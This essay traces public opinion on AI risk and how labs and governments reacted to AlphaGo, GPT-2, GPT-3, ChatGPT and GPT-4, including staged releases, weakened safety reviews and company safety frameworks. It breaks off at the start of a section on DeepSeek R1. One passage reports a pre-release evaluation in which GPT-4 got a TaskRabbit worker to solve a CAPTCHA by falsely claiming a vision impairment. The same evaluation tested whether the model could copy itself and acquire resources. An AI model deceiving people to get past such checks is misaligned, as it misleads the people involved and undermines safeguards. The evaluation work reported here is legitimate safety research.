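Small changes in a poll question's wording can shift the results much more than a year of news. In October 2026, 62% of voters told Reuters' pollsters that AI "could" get out of control and risk humanity's future, while 33% of Americans in the poll by ABC News and its partners saw a "high risk" of human extinction from AI. A person can consistently agree with the first statement and reject the second, but headlines based on the two numbers could give very different pictures of public opinion.

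Questions about speed are just as sensitive. In a late September survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% thought AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). A YouGov poll of 2,051 adults for CBS News about a week earlier found that most wanted to slow AI down and very few wanted to stop it. But most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China (CBS News, 2026, *Will AI harm humans?*).

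These answers don't have to conflict, since a person may hope that both countries will slow down while America stays ahead. But a politician can quote the same poll to argue for either speeding up or slowing down, so it helps to ask people which goal they would give up if they couldn't have both.

In April 2026, the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the American lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. The company found much the same in March 2025, when a majority also wanted to keep the American lead. It doesn't name an outside sponsor for either survey. The Associated Press poll had similar results, though it didn't make people choose. *Most Americans say AI is developing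 too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said this about competing with China.

People outside the United States also lean towards safety. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Participants chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, which differed at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Participants were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. This preference was stronger among people who saw AI as risky, so making AI seem riskier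 might increase it, though the experiment didn't test this.

Three details make the finding less reassuring for anyone who hopes public opinion will slow a race. In China, the preference for safety was not statistically significant. In the sample as a whole, people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs, who are the most likely to know or become decision-makers, favoured safety less strongly than others did. The proposals also didn't mention falling behind another country, so participants didn't have to weigh that against safety.

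### From opinion to law

To test whether participants would do more than agree that AI should be regulated, Battiston and colleagues offered them a choice of three real petitions on Change.org. Almost 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% did. Some of this gap is due to the survey's design, which put the link at the very end. The pessimistic statement increased demand for government intervention but had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced willingness to sign by about 3 points.

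Voters also have other concerns. Even after rising in Navigator's polls, AI was a top-five priority for 21% of Americans in October 2026, compared with 61% for inflation and the cost of living. In August, Ipsos (2026) asked 1,215 adults for the single most important problem facing the country. The economy and jobs came first with 22%. AI had no separate category in the results, and only 7% of answers fell under "other", although some people who chose the economy may have been thinking of AI.

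Battiston and colleagues argue that political parties have little to gain from making AI a central issue, because the statements pulled people towards the middle and nobody yet knows who will win or lose from the technology. The politics has changed since their experiment, and by October 2026 Reuters was calling AI a significant campaign issue. But in the Associated Press poll, 39% trusted neither party on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more.

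Lawmakers have responded to the attention, mostly by writing bills. Hatz and colleagues report that the number of AI bills proposed in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191 that year, more than five times as many as the year before, and passed 14. Many of the state laws dealt with particular uses, such as faked videos in political advertisements or AI in policing, and would do little to slow a company training a frontier model. In early October 2026, roughly two thirds of Americans favoured more regulation, but Congress had still not agreed on a law limiting AI.

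Public anger has sometimes stopped the use of a particular system. During the pandemic, the British government dropped an algorithm that had assigned students' grades in place of exams, after widespread criticism. In 2021 the Dutch government resigned over a fraud-detection system that had led officials to wrongly accuse thousands of families. In both cases people knew who the victims were and which officials were responsible, and the harm had already happened.

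## What followed AlphaGo, GPT-2 and GPT-3?

Companies and governments decide how fast to build AI, so their actions matter as well as what people say in polls. AlphaGo, GPT-2 and GPT-3 were shown long enough ago that researchers have been able to trace what companies and governments did next and, to some extent, why.

### AlphaGo and China's national plan

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI lab DeepMind, beat the South Korean Go master Lee Sedol by four games to one. In May 2017, it beat Ke Jie, then the world's best player, at a tournament in China. On July 20, China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In a book excerpt published by TVO, the investor Kai-Fu Lee points out that the plan came less than two months after Ke Jie's defeat.

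The idea that AlphaGo gave China a "Sputnik moment" comes from two anonymous professors who had advised the government on AI and who spoke to the New York Times. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) reports them as saying that AlphaGo's success made officials immediately reconsider their strategy. Quartz summarised the same article more cautiously, reporting only that the professors said AlphaGo's victories had played a role. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S.* (2017) also credits the Times for the phrase. The professors were in a good position to know, but all three accounts depend on one newspaper's conversation with them.

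The plan originated before Ke Jie's defeat. On September 1, 2016, the Chinese Academy of Engineering held the first meeting of an expert committee for a project called AI 2.0. According to Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016), the science ministry had asked the academy for a strategy to help China lead in AI by 2030, which is also the final plan's target year. In February 2017, three months before Ke Jie lost, the government added AI 2.0 to its list of scientific megaprojects, which come with substantial funding.

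Lee Sedol's defeat came early enough to influence China's national AI plan, but the government already had narrower plans for AI. In April 2016, a month after the match, three government bodies published a five-year plan for robotics, which they can hardly have written in a few weeks. That spring, *“弱人工智能+”时代来了* (2016), an article in a Chinese science journal, said that ministries were hurrying to draw up a three-year plan for AI under "Internet Plus", a policy from 2015. It also said that AlphaGo's matches had revived discussion of AI, so the matches may have made the drafting more urgent even if they didn't start it. Synced (2020) describes a paper by Chinese AI experts that dates the national plan to 2015–2030, which is weak evidence that work on it began in 2015.

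Lee's defeat may have shocked officials, but their plans didn't reflect it at first. In July 2016, four months after the match, the government named 15 megaprojects, and AI wasn't among them. Officials may have settled that list before the match, though.

The people behind AI 2.0 also had other reasons for wanting it. In *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, Pan (2016) mentions AlphaGo as a notable breakthrough, but only after describing how much money was going into AI. Google, Microsoft and other technology companies had bought about 140 AI firms since 2011. Pan also cites the spread of sensors and mobile phones, the growth of data, and demand from Chinese cities and factories. Pan wasn't worried about superintelligence, and thought machines were unlikely to surpass general human intelligence within 60 years.

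China's largest companies had invested heavily in AI well before officials set any targets, according to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018). Ding cites figures showing that more Chinese AI companies started between 2014 and 2016 than in all earlier years combined. Ding calls it a myth that China's AI planning began with the 2017 plan, but also calls Lee's defeat a turning point.

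These two judgements are compatible. AI was sixth among 69 tasks in China's 2016 plan for emerging industries, and a year later it had its own national plan. Lee's defeat probably helped raise AI's priority, but China would almost certainly have had some large AI programme even if Lee had won.

The response was mostly competitive. Kai-Fu Lee reports that China received 48% of the world's venture funding for AI in 2017, passing the United States for the first time. Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the period from the plan to early 2020 the "Go-Go Era" of Chinese AI policy. Ding also found some caution. For example, a book by the research institute of the technology company Tencent called for "strong regulations" on AI, but nothing links the book to AlphaGo.

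### GPT-2 and its nine-month release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and could write several coherent paragraphs on a given topic, though good results often took a few tries. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that OpenAI withheld the full model because it feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and produce abuse, spam and phishing messages in bulk. OpenAI also withheld the training code and data, but published a much smaller model and a paper describing the method.

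OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce its results. It hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and wasn't sure it was the right one. OpenAI released a small model with 124 million parameters in February, then versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

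In late August, about two months before OpenAI finished releasing GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University published their own version of the full model for anybody to download. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain in *OpenGPT-2* that the two students had never worked on language models before. They collected web pages in roughly the way OpenAI's paper described, adapted the code of a similar model called Grover, and kept most of its settings. Google provided the computing power, which was worth about $50,000 at cloud prices. On most of the datasets they tried, their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's.

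Grover's developers, at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, had followed OpenAI's example by holding back their largest model. But their code helped the students build the model that OpenAI was withholding. The students' dataset then spread much further than their model. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that people were still downloading it almost 500,000 times a month.

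In August, OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had copied GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish a copy but decided against it after talking to other researchers. This is one of the few cases in which the debate OpenAI wanted clearly changed what somebody did. In his account, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy complains at length about Google's documentation and error messages, so part of the difficulty of copying the model was tedious engineering unrelated to OpenAI's secrecy.

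OpenAI spent the nine months studying how people might misuse the model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI monitored websites and forums known for spreading disinformation and organising hate groups. Solaiman and colleagues found some people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but none who seemed to have the skills or resources to do it. They attributed this interest, which had declined by mid-May, to press coverage of the announcement. This was a small-scale attention hazard, since OpenAI's warning had reached some of the people it was worried about.

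When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That is limited reassurance, because the most skilled criminals and governments are also the hardest to observe. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had already shown that misuse was possible by training GPT-2 further to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

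Critics suspected OpenAI of wanting publicity. IEEE Spectrum recalls that some accused it of creating hype by exaggerating GPT-2's power, while breaking AI researchers' custom of sharing their models. EFF, a digital rights group, took no position on whether the model should have been withheld but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. OpenAI did get attention, and it ended its GPT-2 announcement by inviting people who were excited about such models to apply for a job.

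GPT-2 was a large advance, however. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern recalls searching an earlier language model's output in late 2016 for a single plausible sentence. The former intern was shocked when GPT-2 wrote a whole story about English-speaking unicorns. In a test at Cornell University, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had helped choose the samples.

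OpenAI may well have wanted both safety and publicity. The delay in releasing GPT-2 doesn't show which mattered more, because OpenAI wasn't selling any product based on the model and so gave up little by waiting.

Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because large language models were the best tools for spotting text written by such models. OpenAI also gave detection as a reason for releasing the full model.

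### Did the caution last?

At first, a few developers, including the Grover team, imitated OpenAI. Hugging Face withheld its large version of GPT-2, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its text generator. But the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters by August, and other developers released models larger than OpenAI's before November. By then OpenAI was continuing its staged release mostly to give the field a complete example to study.

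Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staged release did little good for a model as easy to copy as GPT-2 but might set a precedent. To some extent it did, and four years later Solaiman noted that some experts still recommended the method. OpenAI never released the weights of GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, and seems to have delayed its paper on the model by about four months. DeepMind held back its paper on Gopher, a comparable model, for about nine months. Both companies apparently held back their papers partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

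The leading developers became more secretive, but safety was only one possible reason. Keeping a model's weights private also protects a company's sales of access to it, and secrecy can help the company stay ahead of rivals and avoid regulators' attention. The later secrecy is therefore weak evidence that developers learned caution from GPT-2. They largely abandoned the part of the GPT-2 release that is hardest to explain by profit, the promise to publish the full model once people had had time to prepare.

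Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the experiment in 2019 by saying that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research. In a 2024 essay quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024), Clark warned about using imagined future risks to justify policy, because the timing and severity of harms are so hard to predict. But he stood by OpenAI's 2019 advice that governments should monitor AI more systematically.

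### Who could build another GPT-3?

OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a Rethink Priorities study that Ben Cottier carried out mostly in 2022, traces how other developers came to have similar models.

DeepMind had Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, by December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's paper, but didn't publish anything about it for another year. Several other developers built models at least as large as GPT-3 for their own research, without trying to copy it exactly. Meta did try to copy it, and in May 2022 published OPT-175B, which scored about 2% lower than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests. Meta let approved researchers download the weights. Cottier estimates that more organisations then had a copy of OPT-175B than had ever built a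 comparable model.

Cottier's estimates show how much cheaper GPT-3 became to reproduce in two years. The ranges in brackets are those in which Cottier is 90% confident:

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including trial and error | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
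| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Better chips explain part of the fall, since the ones Meta used could be up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's. Meta could also use software and research that others had published in the meantime.

Money for computing was still the main obstacle, followed by expertise. In a typical project of this kind, computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries. More money could partly make up for less skill. Cottier thinks only the top three to seven AI labs could have replicated GPT-3 in 2022 with a total computing budget of about $2 million, because that budget wouldn't cover many mistakes. He thinks about four people could have done it with $10 million if they had two years of experience between them in training fairly large models. He is 85% confident that no university, state lab or very small company publicly produced a comparable model on its own in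 the two years after GPT-3's release.

OpenAI's paper listed the settings it had used in training, but Cottier estimates that such a list saves only about 8% of the computing needed to replicate a model. OpenAI didn't publish its training code. This probably delayed Meta by only two weeks, but it delayed EleutherAI, a research collective with fewer resources, by about two months.

Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the factors that sped up the spread of similar models but weren't strictly necessary, ahead of donated computing power and free software for training large models. Much of this publicity came after OpenAI let outsiders try GPT-3 and they posted the results on Twitter. Before GPT-3, Google and DeepMind already had the computers, data and engineers, and seem to have lacked only the insight that such models were useful and improved predictably with size.

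Evidence from inside DeepMind suggests a smaller effect. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher there, told Cottier that colleagues had started building larger language models before GPT-3 came out, but that GPT-3 gave the work an extra push. Cottier couldn't separate the effect of the publicity from that of the paper, or from that of what people at rival labs had heard privately.

Cottier's figures are also rough. Many of the ranges span a factor of about ten, and the conclusions about causes rely partly on intuition and on interviews or emails with about 30 experts. The study covers only nine models, all of the same kind, and the project's database has many empty cells. The broad finding that computing power was the main obstacle is better supported than any single number, because it is consistent with who succeeded and who didn't.

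### Is knowing that it works most of the secret?

In 2020, the main thing Google and DeepMind needed from OpenAI seems to have been proof that a model like GPT-3 was possible, since they could supply everything else themselves. But they probably wouldn't have waited long for that insight even if OpenAI had kept it secret. Cottier guesses that if OpenAI hadn't published its papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws, another developer would have made a similar discovery about six months later, with a range of 1 to 18 months.

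Knowing that GPT-3 worked was much less useful to developers without money. EleutherAI knew GPT-3 worked, had OpenAI's settings, and got free computing power from a cloud company, but its model was still only about a ninth of GPT-3's size. The Brown students were able to replicate GPT-2 because $50,000 worth of computing was enough. GPT-3's final training run cost about 240 times as much.

Cost seems to affect who can copy a model more than how soon the first copy appears. The Brown students published their copy of GPT-2, a cheap model, six months after OpenAI announced it. DeepMind had built a better model than GPT-3, a very expensive one, seven months after GPT-3 appeared. The comparison isn't exact, because other groups had copied GPT-2 earlier and DeepMind had begun its work before GPT-3 came out. But it suggests that high costs protect a leading company from students and start-ups and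 do little to hold back its richest rivals.

Even that protection is temporary. Willison reports that by May 2024, anyone could train the smallest version of GPT-2 in 90 minutes for about $20.

Neither language model is a full test of the claim about secrets, however, because OpenAI published the method along with the result both times. A rival that had seen only GPT-3's writing would have known that OpenAI had done something remarkable, but not that it came mainly from making the model larger. Rivals could learn from the paper what to spend their money on, which they might not learn from a product launch or a contest.

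## What followed ChatGPT and GPT-4?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, without a research paper, but its largest rivals hardly needed one. Google and Meta had already built chatbots, and Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind all of these systems. Even so, the release changed what both companies did within weeks.

### Why Google had held back

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, according to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of a New York Times article from April 2023. Google gave the public only a limited version of a later chatbot, LaMDA, starting in August 2022.

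Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Google employees asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed its chance. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* reports that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the head of AI, Jeff Dean, said a company of Google's size had to move "conservatively". They worried about answers that sounded right but were badly wrong. Gizmodo adds that they feared such mistakes would damage trust in Google's other products, a problem a start-up doesn't have.

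Google also had commercial reasons to wait. *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), a Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, points out that a single answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links, and that Google might be liable for a harmful one. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company forced her out in 2020, thought Google had too little to gain from risking its reputation.

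Earlier failures had made the industry nervous. In 2016 Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay in less than a day because users got it to write racist messages. Two weeks before ChatGPT came out, Meta released Galactica, a system for summarising science, and withdrew it after three days of criticism. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot stayed online but attracted little interest. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said it was boring because Meta had made it safe.

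These failure demonstrations made companies more careful, in some cases for years. But the companies mostly feared embarrassment, so their caution depended on what the public would forgive. One Google employee told the Post that people were more lenient with OpenAI because it was newer and had "fewer sins to pay for".

Google may also have been closer to a launch than its executives suggested. Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer, said the company had planned to release LaMDA fully by the end of 2022. If so, ChatGPT sped up a launch that was coming anyway. Lemoine is only one source, though, and he is best known for claiming that LaMDA was sentient.

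### Code red

More than a million people signed up for ChatGPT in its first five days, which OpenAI hadn't expected. Neuron Makers, an online book, quotes Liam Fedus, a scientist who worked on ChatGPT, as saying the team hadn't wanted to "oversell it as a big fundamental advance". Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified in 2026 that the board had been extremely concerned because nobody had told it about the release, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*.

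By December 22, Google was treating ChatGPT as a "code red" threat to its search business, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022). In public, the company still sounded cautious. Google executive James Manyika warned that month of an "extraordinary range of risks", as quoted in Curry's *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly* (2022). Privately, its top lawyer, Kent Walker, told research and safety executives that Pichai was pushing hard to release Google's AI, and asked them to fast-track projects.

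Google announced its chatbot Bard on February 6, 2023, and Microsoft presented a chatbot for its search engine Bing the next day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly wanted a contest. *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete* (Bove, 2023) quotes him as saying of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance." He also called the contest "a new race". Bing had about 3% of the search market and Google 93%, so Microsoft had far less to lose from a bad answer.

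Google's advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and its parent company lost more than $100 billion in market value. The financial analyst Dan Ives wrote that investors were now worried about Google's efforts in AI and its ability to defend its search business. Such pressure gives a company a reason to test its products properly and fix mistakes, but an equally strong reason to hurry. Google opened Bard to some users on March 21, and The Decoder reports that it wanted to add generative AI within months to all its services with more than a billion users.

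Later in 2023, Nadella backed away from some of his claims for Bing and attributed them to "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023). By then Google had reorganised much of its work around the threat.

The start-ups were only partly a reaction to ChatGPT. Former Google researchers had already founded Character.AI, Cohere, Adept and Inflection to build large language models, partly out of frustration with how little Google released. ChatGPT made it easier for such companies to raise money, and others soon joined them. The French company Mistral started in April 2023, and Elon Musk announced xAI in July.

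### Did companies weaken their safety reviews?

The best evidence comes from two investigations in April 2023. The New York Times spoke to 15 current and former employees of Google and Microsoft. Bloomberg's article, which Insurance Journal reprinted as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), relies on accounts from 18 current and former Google workers. Both news organisations also saw internal documents.

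Google proposed a "green lane" to shorten its assessment of harms and made some of its standards easier to meet. The company scores products on several measures before launch. In December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led its responsible innovation group, told her staff that some compromises might be necessary. Products still had to score 100% on child safety, but 80 or 85% might be enough on fairness (Google's term for reducing bias), instead of the 99% the group would otherwise have wanted.

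Employees who tried Bard before its launch found that its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash and its advice on scuba diving could kill. In March, two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking the release. According to two people familiar with the matter, she removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai disputed this, saying that reviewers weren't supposed to decide whether an experiment should go ahead, that she had added risks to their list, and that a group of senior leaders made the decision. Google went ahead with the launch, which executives had made a priority, despite the reviewers' objections.

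Many of the witnesses worked in teams that were losing influence, which may have coloured their accounts. Others at Google thought the checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than its competitors. The code red also removed some ordinary bureaucracy. Before it, engineers sometimes had trouble getting access to Google's own best models, and some tried other companies' models to get ideas.

The two investigations are good evidence that Google lowered some of its standards and gave its reviewers less power. But neither measured how much testing time fell, and they can't support a precise figure for the loss of safety.

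Some of the changes at Microsoft came too early for ChatGPT to have caused them. Ethicists at the company had warned about a planned chatbot ten months before Bard's launch, and Microsoft began breaking up one of its largest ethics teams in October 2022. It laid off the rest of the team in March 2023, though it said hundreds of other employees still worked on ethics. That month a Microsoft executive, Sam Schillace, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things the company could fix later. He believed the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, sometimes with a head start of only weeks.

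AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety* quotes the institute's managing director, Sarah Myers West, calling the competition a *race to the bottom*, in which rivals cut safety in turn because each fears losing to the others. Google's behaviour fits this description well. OpenAI's is harder to classify because it rushed out ChatGPT while spending months testing a stronger model.

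### GPT-4 and the call for a pause

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*, and released it about seven months later, on March 14, 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) attributes the wait partly to "acceleration risk", the danger that a release would intensify racing, lower safety standards and bring powerful AI sooner.

OpenAI asked expert forecasters how it could reduce this risk. They predicted that waiting another six months would help, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's. OpenAI didn't wait the extra six months. It also said recent releases had shown that quiet launches have limits, especially when a new capability is easy for people to try. It didn't name ChatGPT, which had launched quietly and still drawn a great deal of attention.

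OpenAI's forecasts are unusual evidence because developers rarely publish predictions that their own releases will speed up a race. They are only predictions, though, and OpenAI called its methods experimental. The seven-month wait to release GPT-4 shows some caution, since the model could have earned money in that time, but part of the work done then also improved the product.

OpenAI also let outsiders look for dangerous abilities. It gave early versions of GPT-4 to Christiano's Alignment Research Center, which tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without help. The model was bad at this. In one task, however, it asked a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. The testers never had the final version and couldn't train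 the model further, so they called for more experiments before anyone drew firm conclusions.

CSET thought the published account of GPT-4's risks signaled caution less effectively than it might have, because rivals paid more attention to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released four months earlier.

About two weeks after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to agree on safety rules. It also called on governments to impose a pause if the labs refused. More than 1,000 people signed within days, including Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The same week, Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT, mainly over privacy.

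The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic didn't sign the letter. Musk did, although he had registered xAI earlier in March. In April, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. He was correcting a claim in an earlier draft of the letter, and companies often go months between their largest training runs, so this wasn't necessarily a pause.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, announced on May 1 that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He was also alarmed by the race between companies, and said Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until Microsoft's new Bing challenged its main business.

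On May 30, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed, which made it harder to dismiss the danger as science fiction. But the statement didn't ask them to do anything, and none of them had signed a letter two months earlier that called for a halt to their most important work.

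### Governments and the first safety frameworks

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic. They promised to have staff and outsiders test new models before release, to protect unreleased weights from theft, and to report what their models could and couldn't do. OpenAI had already done some of this with GPT-4, so the promises required little new work from the more careful companies.

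President Biden's executive order of October 30 went further by requiring companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and to share the results of their safety tests. No publicly known model had used that much computing power, so the rule would affect only future models.

Two days later, Britain opened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain and the United States each set up a safety institute to test advanced models.

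Companies also began publishing safety frameworks in these months. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, promising to pause training if the required safeguards weren't ready. The Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, which later became METR, had helped develop the idea. Before the summit, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, which gave the others a reason to write something similar. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

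The frameworks turned the letter's demand into something companies could accept. The letter had called for everyone to stop immediately because nobody knew how dangerous the next models would be, whereas a framework let a company continue until its own tests found a specific danger. This made a pause much less likely, but it also gave staff and outsiders a written standard to hold the company to.

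It is hard to say how much of this activity resulted from seeing ChatGPT and GPT-4. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, before either existed, though lawmakers strengthened the rules for general-purpose models in 2023. The timing of the American and British measures makes a connection to the two models very likely. But officials were also listening to Hinton and the people behind the two public statements, who told them how to interpret the models.

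### What lasted

None of the leading companies paused. Before the six months were over, Anthropic had released Claude 2 and Google was training Gemini to compete with GPT-4. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

Britain and the United States kept their AI safety institutes but renamed them. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, with less emphasis on safety in its mission. Companies kept their safety frameworks and more companies adopted them, although Anthropic later weakened its promise to pause. The European rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. They may be the most durable result of the alarm of 2023, because companies can't rewrite them as they can their own policies.

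The competition lasted better than the caution. By December 2025, Google had caught up so far that Altman declared a code red at OpenAI, according to Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*. Spending on computing also kept growing. PYMNTS's *Microsoft vs. Google and the Battle for AI Cloud Infrastructure* reports that in mid-2023 Microsoft's finance chief expected its capital spending to rise every quarter, and Google's finance chief said AI was the main reason for its higher investment. Companies worldwide invested $252 billion in AI in 2024 and about $582 billion in 2025, according to Stanford University figures cited by Laurence (2026) in *ChatGPT a 4 ans*.

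The British and US governments gave far less to AI safety than Microsoft invested in OpenAI. In April 2023 the British government gave £100 million, about $125 million, to the taskforce that became its safety institute, and in 2024 the US Congress gave the American institute up to $10 million. Microsoft's investment, announced in January 2023, was $10 billion, which is 80 times the British sum and at least 1,000 times the American one.

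These sums aren't strictly comparable. Testing a model costs far less than building one, a rule can slow a company without costing the government much, and companies don't publish what they spend on safety. Staff numbers allow a rough comparison. In early 2023 the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, said that researchers building AI outnumbered those working on safety by 30 to 1.

### Proof of demand or proof of capability?

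Google's reaction suggests that ChatGPT served mainly as *proof of demand*, or evidence that many people want a product. ChatGPT used a version of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI's business customers already had. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told the Washington Post that the underlying technology wasn't necessarily better than Google's or Meta's. For years, Google's staff had been sending memos about adding a chatbot to search. In December 2022 its executives learned mainly that millions of people would use a language model despite its mistakes, and little about what one could do.

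This also fits Gebru's explanation. ChatGPT's success gave Google a business reason to release a chatbot, because people might use a rival's chatbot instead of Google's search engine. It gave Google no reason to stop waiting if the company had been holding out for a safer chatbot.

OpenAI had spent two years training its models on people's ratings of their answers, which made ChatGPT easier to use than a model without that training. People may have wanted it partly because it was better in ways that researchers' tests missed.

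Microsoft is a clearer exception. Nadella wanted to invest in OpenAI before the public had seen ChatGPT. In April 2022, Microsoft was already preparing to put another $10 billion into the company. GeekWire reports on an email from that month, made public in a 2026 trial, in which Nadella wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. Microsoft had once been a small software supplier to IBM and then outgrew it. That summer he tried OpenAI's newest model, which must have been an early GPT-4 or something close to it. At his request, it translated the Persian poet Rumi into Urdu and then wrote the result in English letters, and it did both very well. He then pushed every product team at Microsoft to adopt AI.

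So a private demonstration of the model's capability helped set off the Bing launch, without a mass audience to prove demand. But Nadella's position was unusual because Microsoft had already invested in OpenAI, he could try the model himself, and Bing had very little business to lose. Google's executives had more to lose, and they acted when the public took up ChatGPT.

GPT-4's release partly tests whether Google was reacting to proof of capability, because GPT-4 was a much larger advance than ChatGPT's model. If Google was, its strongest reaction should have come after the release on March 14, 2023. By then it had already declared the code red, relaxed its fairness standard and announced Bard. Its rush to launch products therefore can't have been a response to GPT-4's public release, although Bing had been running on the model since February.

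Google made larger changes to its research after GPT-4 came out. In April it merged its two main AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, to speed up its work, and in May it announced that it was training Gemini. The size of the merger suggests that Google had fallen behind in the models themselves, since it could have kept improving Bard if it only wanted a popular chatbot. However, it may have been planning the merger since the code red.

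The most prominent warnings also came after GPT-4. The open letter called for a pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and Hinton spoke out within two months of the model's release. Many of the letter's signers had not called for a pause in the months after ChatGPT came out. Google's managers had likewise not hurried, though they had been able to see for years roughly what chatbots could do.

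GPT-4's release doesn't fully show whether Google was reacting to a better model or to a growing business, because OpenAI offered GPT-4 to paying ChatGPT subscribers on the day it came out. A cleaner test would need a model that was clearly ahead of its rivals but unavailable to the public.

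## What followed DeepSeek R1?

OpenAI's o1 model comes closer to testing how much rivals learn from a result alone than GPT-2 and GPT-3 did, because OpenAI published its methods along with those earlier models. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering and released a preview on September 12, 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American school students, compared with 12% for the company's earlier model GPT-4o. Charts showed scores rising steadily with more training in reasoning and more time to think, so rivals could see where to use their computing power.

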